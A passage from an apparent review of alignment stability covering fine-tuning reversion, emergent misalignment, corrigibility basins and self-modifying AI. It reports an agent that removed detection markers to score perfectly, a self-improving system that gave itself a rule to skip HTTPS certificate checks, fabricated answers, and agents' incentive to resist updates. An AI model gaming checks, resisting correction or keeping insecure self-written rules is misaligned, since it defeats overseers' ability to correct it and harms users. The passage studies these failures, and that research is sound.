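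*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single examples. It attributes most of the reversion to examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports comparable safety losses without such examples. They are therefore sufficient but not necessary to cause reversion, so filtering them out does not guarantee that a model stays aligned.

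### How curvature turns training towards unsafe directions

A geometric argument suggests that harmless fine-tuning should leave safety alone. If 100 directions out of a billion matter for safety, a random update has only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real updates are not random and that curvature can turn them towards the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

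- Safety depends strongly on a few directions in parameter space and hardly at all on the rest.
- The fine-tuning gradient at first has almost no component in those directions.
- As the parameters move, the gradient turns towards them at a definite rate.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let the loss of safety be ½λs², so that s is the sensitive direction, and let the fine-tuning loss be −u + cus. At the start, u = s = 0 and the gradient points entirely along u. Gradient flow gives

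du/dt = 1 − cs, ds/dt = −cu.

Early on, u is about t and s is about −ct²/2, so the loss of safety is about λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the loss is 0.00001 at time 0.1, 0.008 at time 0.5 and 0.125 at time 1. Doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16, so it starts too small to be detected by checking only the first update.

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind. They measure the loss of safety by the relative entropy between the original and fine-tuned models on safety-relevant prompts. This relative entropy would be a natural V for safety training, and under the condition it rises from zero. They assume that the original model is exactly optimal for safety, so movement in a sensitive direction can only reduce safety.

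The bound holds for gradient flow near the start of training and does not determine where training ends. If the initial gradient has a small component ε in the sensitive directions, and γ measures how strongly the gradient turns towards them, the bound on movement contains γt²/2 − εt. This is positive only after time 2ε/γ, when the neglected terms may matter. The abstract calls alignment fragility an "intrinsic geometric property", but the theorem shows it only for models and tasks that meet the condition.

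The experiments test parts of the condition but not the t⁴ law. Gradients from 100 safe replies showed that sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. But if each reply contributed one gradient, the gradients could span at most 100 of the 4,096 dimensions examined, so some concentration was certain. The experiments did not measure how the gradient turns, because that takes too much computation.

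They also fine-tuned two small models on several datasets. A judge model rated the two models' replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
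| Chat summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems badly damaged Qwen's safety. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but fine-tuning the Llama model with LoRA on either summaries or maths problems did not affect its safety. Aligned behaviour can therefore survive some changes in training data.

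An overlap score, calculated from how far each model's weights had moved in the sensitive directions, was used to predict the damage. Under full fine-tuning, the score separated harmful from harmless datasets with one exception. Under LoRA, it did not clearly separate them. Because the score requires the fine-tuned weights, a developer can calculate it only after training, though before testing the model's behaviour.

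*When Safety Routing Breaks*, by contrast, reports that alignment training makes the model's safety geometry flatter and that harmless fine-tuning makes it sharp again in late layers. After this fine-tuning, the model still represents the danger of a request but no longer reliably refuses it. The two findings can both be true, because sensitivities of 100, 1 and 1 could become 10, 0.1 and 0.1 after alignment, which is ten times flatter but just as concentrated. Only a comparison with the model before alignment shows how alignment training itself changes the curvature.

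### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and training on bad advice in a single field, such as medicine or finance, can also cause it.

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on narrow bad data activates an unpleasant one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity, that controlled the misaligned behaviour particularly effectively. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of replies, and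 adjusting features in misaligned models returned them almost to normal. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that small amounts of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, were enough to reverse misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating phases of bad and good financial advice. In their first runs, about 40 examples of good advice removed most of the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned through a second phase of bad advice.

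That apparent immunity conflicts with rehearsal priming, which should make a second misalignment faster. But the good answers in Rao and colleagues' data were much longer than the bad ones. After they equalised the lengths, bad advice misaligned the model again, which removes the conflict. It is less clear whether realignment was still fast. Their abstract says the fast realignment largely disappeared, but their results section still describes realignment soon after the correction. The figure of 40 examples is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much data is needed to realign the model.

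The measurements also depend on the method. Rao and colleagues asked eight questions 50 times each and counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same replies, and that the usual measure does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

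A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and behave well otherwise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for such narrow solutions. They found no strong runs with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that ordinary training more easily reaches the broad solution, in which the model also behaves badly elsewhere, but not that this solution is more stable once reached.

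Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution more directly in 2026. They obtained a narrow one by adding a relative-entropy penalty on changes in behaviour outside the chosen field. The broad solution had a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations, which is evidence that it lies in a wider well, and noisy training would favour a wider well. This doesn't show how the broad solution compares with the aligned state, and the reversal experiments suggest that changing the training data quickly moves a model out of either one.

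Developers can also try to prevent training from reaching the broad solution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work in which a penalty on misaligned features failed by the second pass through the data because training bypassed it. The paper's own method removes the relevant directions from the updates, and the misalignment did not return in a second pass. A penalty only discourages parameter changes along a direction, while removal prevents them however long training lasts. But this does not guarantee aligned behaviour. In another experiment that the paper cites, a model learned to express an unwanted trait through directions that the developers had not penalised.

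## Self-correction and self-modification

In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the new training data. AI systems can also help change themselves, for example by rewriting their own instructions or helping to design their successors. Some researchers argue that a nearly aligned system would use this influence to repair its remaining errors. Alignment would then have a basin of attraction, so developers would only have to get a system close to alignment.

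### The case for a basin

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known version of this argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). A corrigible system, in his broad sense, helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most goal-directed agents with a slightly wrong idea of what their overseer wants would build successors that share their own preferences, and so would pass the error on. A corrigible agent would try to build successors that share the overseer's preferences. It can do this despite its error, because even a rough idea of someone's preferences is enough to predict that they would want that idea to become more accurate. Christiano compares successive versions of such a system to a walk along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

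The system's reason for accepting correction matters. Christiano warns that if an agent accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and expects correction to serve them, a slight difference in values would make the two adversaries. His argument concerns agents that instead accept correction because the overseer wants them to.

Roger Dearnaley makes a broader claim in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*. A constructed object gets its purpose from its maker, so misalignment is a design flaw that ought to be corrected, and even crude approximations to alignment should lie in the basin. Dearnaley's follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, lists three conditions:

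1. The system must be willing to change whatever it uses to choose between outcomes. It cannot judge such a change by its present goals, because by that standard every change looks bad. The willingness must also last for as long as improvement is possible.
2. The changes must aim at what people want. The system has to understand that people want it to be aligned, and it has to care.
3. Repeated changes must make net progress without leaving the basin on the way. Dearnaley expects this to be a large research project, so the system and the people working with it need considerable scientific ability.

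A system can know what its makers want without wanting it too, so the condition that the system must care already requires some alignment, as Dearnaley accepts. Dearnaley also notes that a model trained on human writing may by default reason as if it were human, with interests of its own.

### From an argument to a map

The claim is about how today's error determines tomorrow's, so one can write it as a map. Let e be the system's error, with e = 0 for full alignment, and suppose that each round of self-correction gives

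next e = e²/0.5.

A system with an error of 0.1 removes 80% of it in one round. At 0.4 it removes only 20%, and above 0.5 its attempted repairs increase the error. Starting from 0.4, the error falls to 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08, while from 0.6 it rises to 0.72 and 1.04. The basin of attraction consists of all errors below 0.5, and within it the error e is a Lyapunov function.

I chose this formula's shape only for illustration. A real certificate would need a measured map, a known boundary and evidence that the system starts inside that boundary. Nobody has supplied any of these for an AI system. Christiano calls his argument "not at all formal". Dearnaley tries to estimate the basin's size by listing the reasoning steps that would persuade an AI to correct itself, along with the background knowledge each step requires. He suggests questioning language models to see whether they understand the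 steps. This could show that a model can follow the argument, but not how large an error the model could have and still act on the argument.

### Three ways for self-correction to fail

A system may correct itself towards a mistaken idea of what people want. If that idea is off by 0.1 and the system measures its error only against the idea, the map becomes

next e = 0.1 + (e − 0.1)²/0.5.

A start at 0.4 then leads to 0.28, 0.16 and 0.11, and the error settles at 0.1. Christiano replies that the most important preferences are easy to predict. A system can predict, without an accurate model of people, that they want the off button to work and do not want to be deceived, and he expects such predictions to improve as systems become smarter. If the system gets these right, people can correct the rest. This is a good reply for errors that people notice, but it does not cover errors that they share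 or enjoy, such as a taste for flattery. Feedback is also a poor guide to motives, because overseers can usually see what a system did but not why.

Errors in the correcting faculty are harder to repair, because the system relies on that faculty to find errors. Online commenters have compared this to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can fix almost any fault by sending an update, but if an update disables the radio receiver, the probe cannot receive another. Suppose a fault of size y in the correcting faculty lowers the map's boundary from 0.5 to 0.5 − y. With y = 0.2 the boundary is 0.3, and the start at 0.4, which used to converge, now leads to 0.53 and then 0.95. Reducing e does not reduce y.

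People outside the system could repair the faculty, provided the system lets them. Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility does not protect against failures of reliability, and proposes adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove the incentive to resist updates. The agent predicts how much reward it would get if it could block an update without giving up any reward, and it receives that amount if it accepts the update. If it expects 10 from blocking, it also gets 10 for accepting, so it gains nothing by resisting. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents that the agent creates. Experiments in two gridworlds produced the intended behaviour. The method is meant to make the agent accept updates, but people still have to supply the right ones.

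Capability may also grow faster than error shrinks. Suppose potential harm equals the error times the system's capability. Suppose also that capability starts at 1 and doubles each round. From e = 0.4, potential harm rises from 0.40 to 0.82 in two rounds, then falls to 0.23 by the fourth. If self-correction instead removes 20% of the error each round, potential harm grows by 60% per round forever, even though the error tends to zero.

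Defenders of the basin can answer that capability also speeds up repair, since a smarter system predicts people better and does better alignment research. But greater capability may also weaken people's ability to help. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares asking people to judge the plans of a vastly more capable AI with asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He also doubts that automated alignment research removes the problem, because once people hand over all further work, the combined system is either aligned or not, and the outcome depends on the starting point. He thinks researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

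Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons rather than be a principle it explicitly considers. Whether this is true of trained networks is an empirical question, and Christiano's reply includes no way to check it in advance.

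### Slow drift

Christiano expects a corrigible system to manage gradual drift in its values unless the drift is large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. The map shows how such a limit can arise. Add a constant push d, perhaps from continued learning or a changing environment:

next e = e²/0.5 + d.

With d = 0.05, every system that starts with an error below about 0.44 converges to an error of about 0.06. At d = 0.125 the stable equilibrium and the boundary of its basin meet, and for any larger d neither exists. With d = 0.13, a system that starts perfectly aligned has an error of 0.24 after ten rounds. Over the next five rounds the error rises by only about 0.005 per round and seems to have levelled off, but it reaches 0.30 after twenty rounds and 0.97 after twenty-nine.

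Alex Turner, who studies how training shapes an agent's values, has argued that an agent's dominant values will resist drift. Critics answer that this may protect one central value but not the others, and that it does not help against changes too slow to notice. Concern for people could also be lost over a long chain of successors. If each handover from one system to the next has a 99% chance of preserving it, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred handovers. If a faulty handover removes a tendency to acquire resources, that tendency is more likely to return, because resources are useful for almost any goal. Concern for people has no similar reason to return, so someone outside the system would have to restore it.

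### Whether aims survive reflection

A property of an AI system is reflectively stable if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe how a system whose alignment is not reflectively stable could lose that alignment as it becomes better at planning.

Suppose an assistant aims to help a company, is currently writing a report for it, and is about to search a database. If the search fails, a good planner tries another source. If the report turns out to be pointless, it drops the report. Lucassen and colleagues suggest a general rule of reconsidering any part of the plan whenever planning afresh from that point would change what to do next. Applied without limit, the rule also covers the aim of helping the company. If the assistant would give up that aim on reflection, it has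 stayed aligned only because it has not yet reflected, and better planning will end its alignment.

To test how closely models follow the rule, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that do not factor easily and told them to try factoring first. They recorded when each model switched to the quadratic formula, then interrupted the working at intervals to ask whether it should switch. A second test measured planning in a simple gambling task, and a third measured the pressure towards stable preferences. Larger and more capable models stepped back more and had less stable preferences. This is early evidence for the mechanism, but two of the three tests compared only two models, and giving up on factoring is very different from abandoning the goal of helping people.

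These findings also point to a tension in the basin argument. Dearnaley requires a system willing to revise its goals, but Lucassen and colleagues worry about that willingness. The argument holds only if the system will revise every mistaken goal while keeping the aim of serving people, which guides the revision.

### Formal results on self-modification

For idealised agents, whether a goal survives self-modification depends on how the agent evaluates its future. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed this in 2016. Suppose an agent's goal is to deliver parcels. It can keep that goal and deliver 80 parcels, or replace it with a goal that gives a score of 100 for doing nothing.

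| How the agent evaluates its future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 80 | 100 | Replace |
| By its present goal, ignoring that a new goal will change its actions | 80 | 80 | Indifferent |
| By its present goal, expecting its actions to change | 80 | 0 | Keep |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless only for agents that evaluate the future as described in the last row. Their theorem assumes the agent is perfectly rational. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak showed in 2020 that if an agent sometimes chooses a suboptimal action, self-modification can make its misalignment grow exponentially. In their model, an agent that chooses perfectly but starts with slightly wrong values gets no worse over time.

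An agent that protects its goal also protects the errors in it, so its error e stays the same from one step to the next. Full alignment is then stable but not asymptotically stable, and it has no basin of attraction. Christiano's corrigible agent avoids this problem because its goal refers to the overseer's preferences. It can keep that goal fixed while it improves its estimate of what the overseer prefers.

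Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Every rewrite is therefore an improvement by the machine's own utility function, much as a Lyapunov function must fall at every step. The guarantee is only as good as that utility function and the machine's assumptions about the world, and the machine will miss useful rewrites that it cannot prove useful. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built a practical variant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces proofs with benchmark tests. In one experiment, they used it to try to stop its agents from making up the output of software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect made-up output.

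Proofs are harder when the successor is smarter than its designer, because the designer cannot simulate everything the successor will do and so needs a general reason to trust its conclusions. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why an agent that acts only on proofs has difficulty finding such a reason. By Löb's theorem, a consistent mathematical theory that includes arithmetic can prove "if this theory proves P, then P is true" only for statements P that it already proves. The agent therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using the same theory will be right. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

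Replacing proof with probability helps somewhat. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an idealised reasoner that learns to trust its own future probabilities. However, the result holds only in the limit as running time grows, and it concerns the same algorithm with more time to compute, not a successor with a new design.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Current language models can already revise their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to draft a new one, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that no further change was needed. He told them to improve themselves, to make themselves happier, or to do whatever they liked. Each model had three runs under each instruction, for a total of 54, and each run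 was normally limited to 20 rounds.

Claude Opus 4.5 declared itself finished in all nine of its runs, in three of them after writing only one prompt. GPT-4o did so in one of nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's unfinished runs to 101 rounds, and the model still had not declared itself finished. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but in a typical round about 30% of the distinct words were new. In round 50, it kept the same eight sections, replaced words such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded", and described the result as a remarkable evolution.

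To find out whether such changes affected behaviour, Stroganov sampled 20 of GPT-4o's revisions. For each one, GPT-4o answered a test question under the old prompt and under the new one, and a second instance of GPT-4o compared the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. A preference counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and none of the 20 did. The judge's choice flipped with the order every time, which would also happen if it favoured an answer for its position. The old and new versions may therefore still behave differently, even though this judge could not tell them apart.

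The same test gave a different result for GPT-5.1, whose new prompt produced the better answer in 3 comparisons and the worse one in 8, with 7 undecided. This is weak evidence of decline, because a split at least this unfavourable would occur by chance about 11% of the time. However, all of these changes had passed the model's own tests.

A prompt's wording can also settle while the model's behaviour keeps changing. Stroganov measures the similarity of successive prompts as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. If a prompt has 100 distinct words and a revision changes "never" to "always" in a rule about hiding errors, the similarity is still 0.98. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts from most runs of every model, but Stroganov points out that this measures the prompts' content rather than the models' behaviour.

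When a model stops revising the prompt, the revision process has reached an equilibrium. The experiment doesn't show whether that equilibrium attracts nearby prompts, because every run began with the same empty prompt. One could test for a basin of attraction by inserting a harmful instruction into a finished prompt, restarting the process and checking whether the model removes it. Repeating this with increasingly severe instructions would begin to locate the basin's boundary.

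### Limits on measured drift

A developer could also stop a self-improving system when it has moved too far from where it began. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 tasks each in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each cycle the model answers a task, receives feedback and tries again, for up to 20 cycles. Its parameters never change. A "goal drift index" compares each answer with the first one:

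index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.12 × change in vocabulary + 0.21 × change in format + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers.

A run stops if the index exceeds 0.44, quality stops changing, the answer breaks all of its constraints, or a drop in quality becomes too likely.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
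| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The average index rose at first, then levelled off below the limit within about five cycles. But on the truthfulness tasks, the answers broke their constraints 170 times, including 91 fabrications, while the average index stayed acceptable. The averages also didn't show that on one task the model kept alternating between two kinds of solution.

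The index measures distance from the first answer, so correcting a false first answer counts as drift, while repeating it does not. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long answer may barely change the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a misaligned starting point. They also report no results without the drift limit, so the experiment cannot show how much the limit helped. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, but only the second matches the count of 173 out of 189. It also describes the calibration set as both 6 and 18 tasks.

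The most direct evidence on self-repair comes from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. The experiment used a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. Roesner and Kohno added tasks that rewarded ignoring HTTPS certificates, which let a program check that it is connected to the right website. The system wrote itself a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. If a benchmark does not test whether programs check certificates, removing the instruction does not raise the score, so improvement based on that score does not favor removing it.
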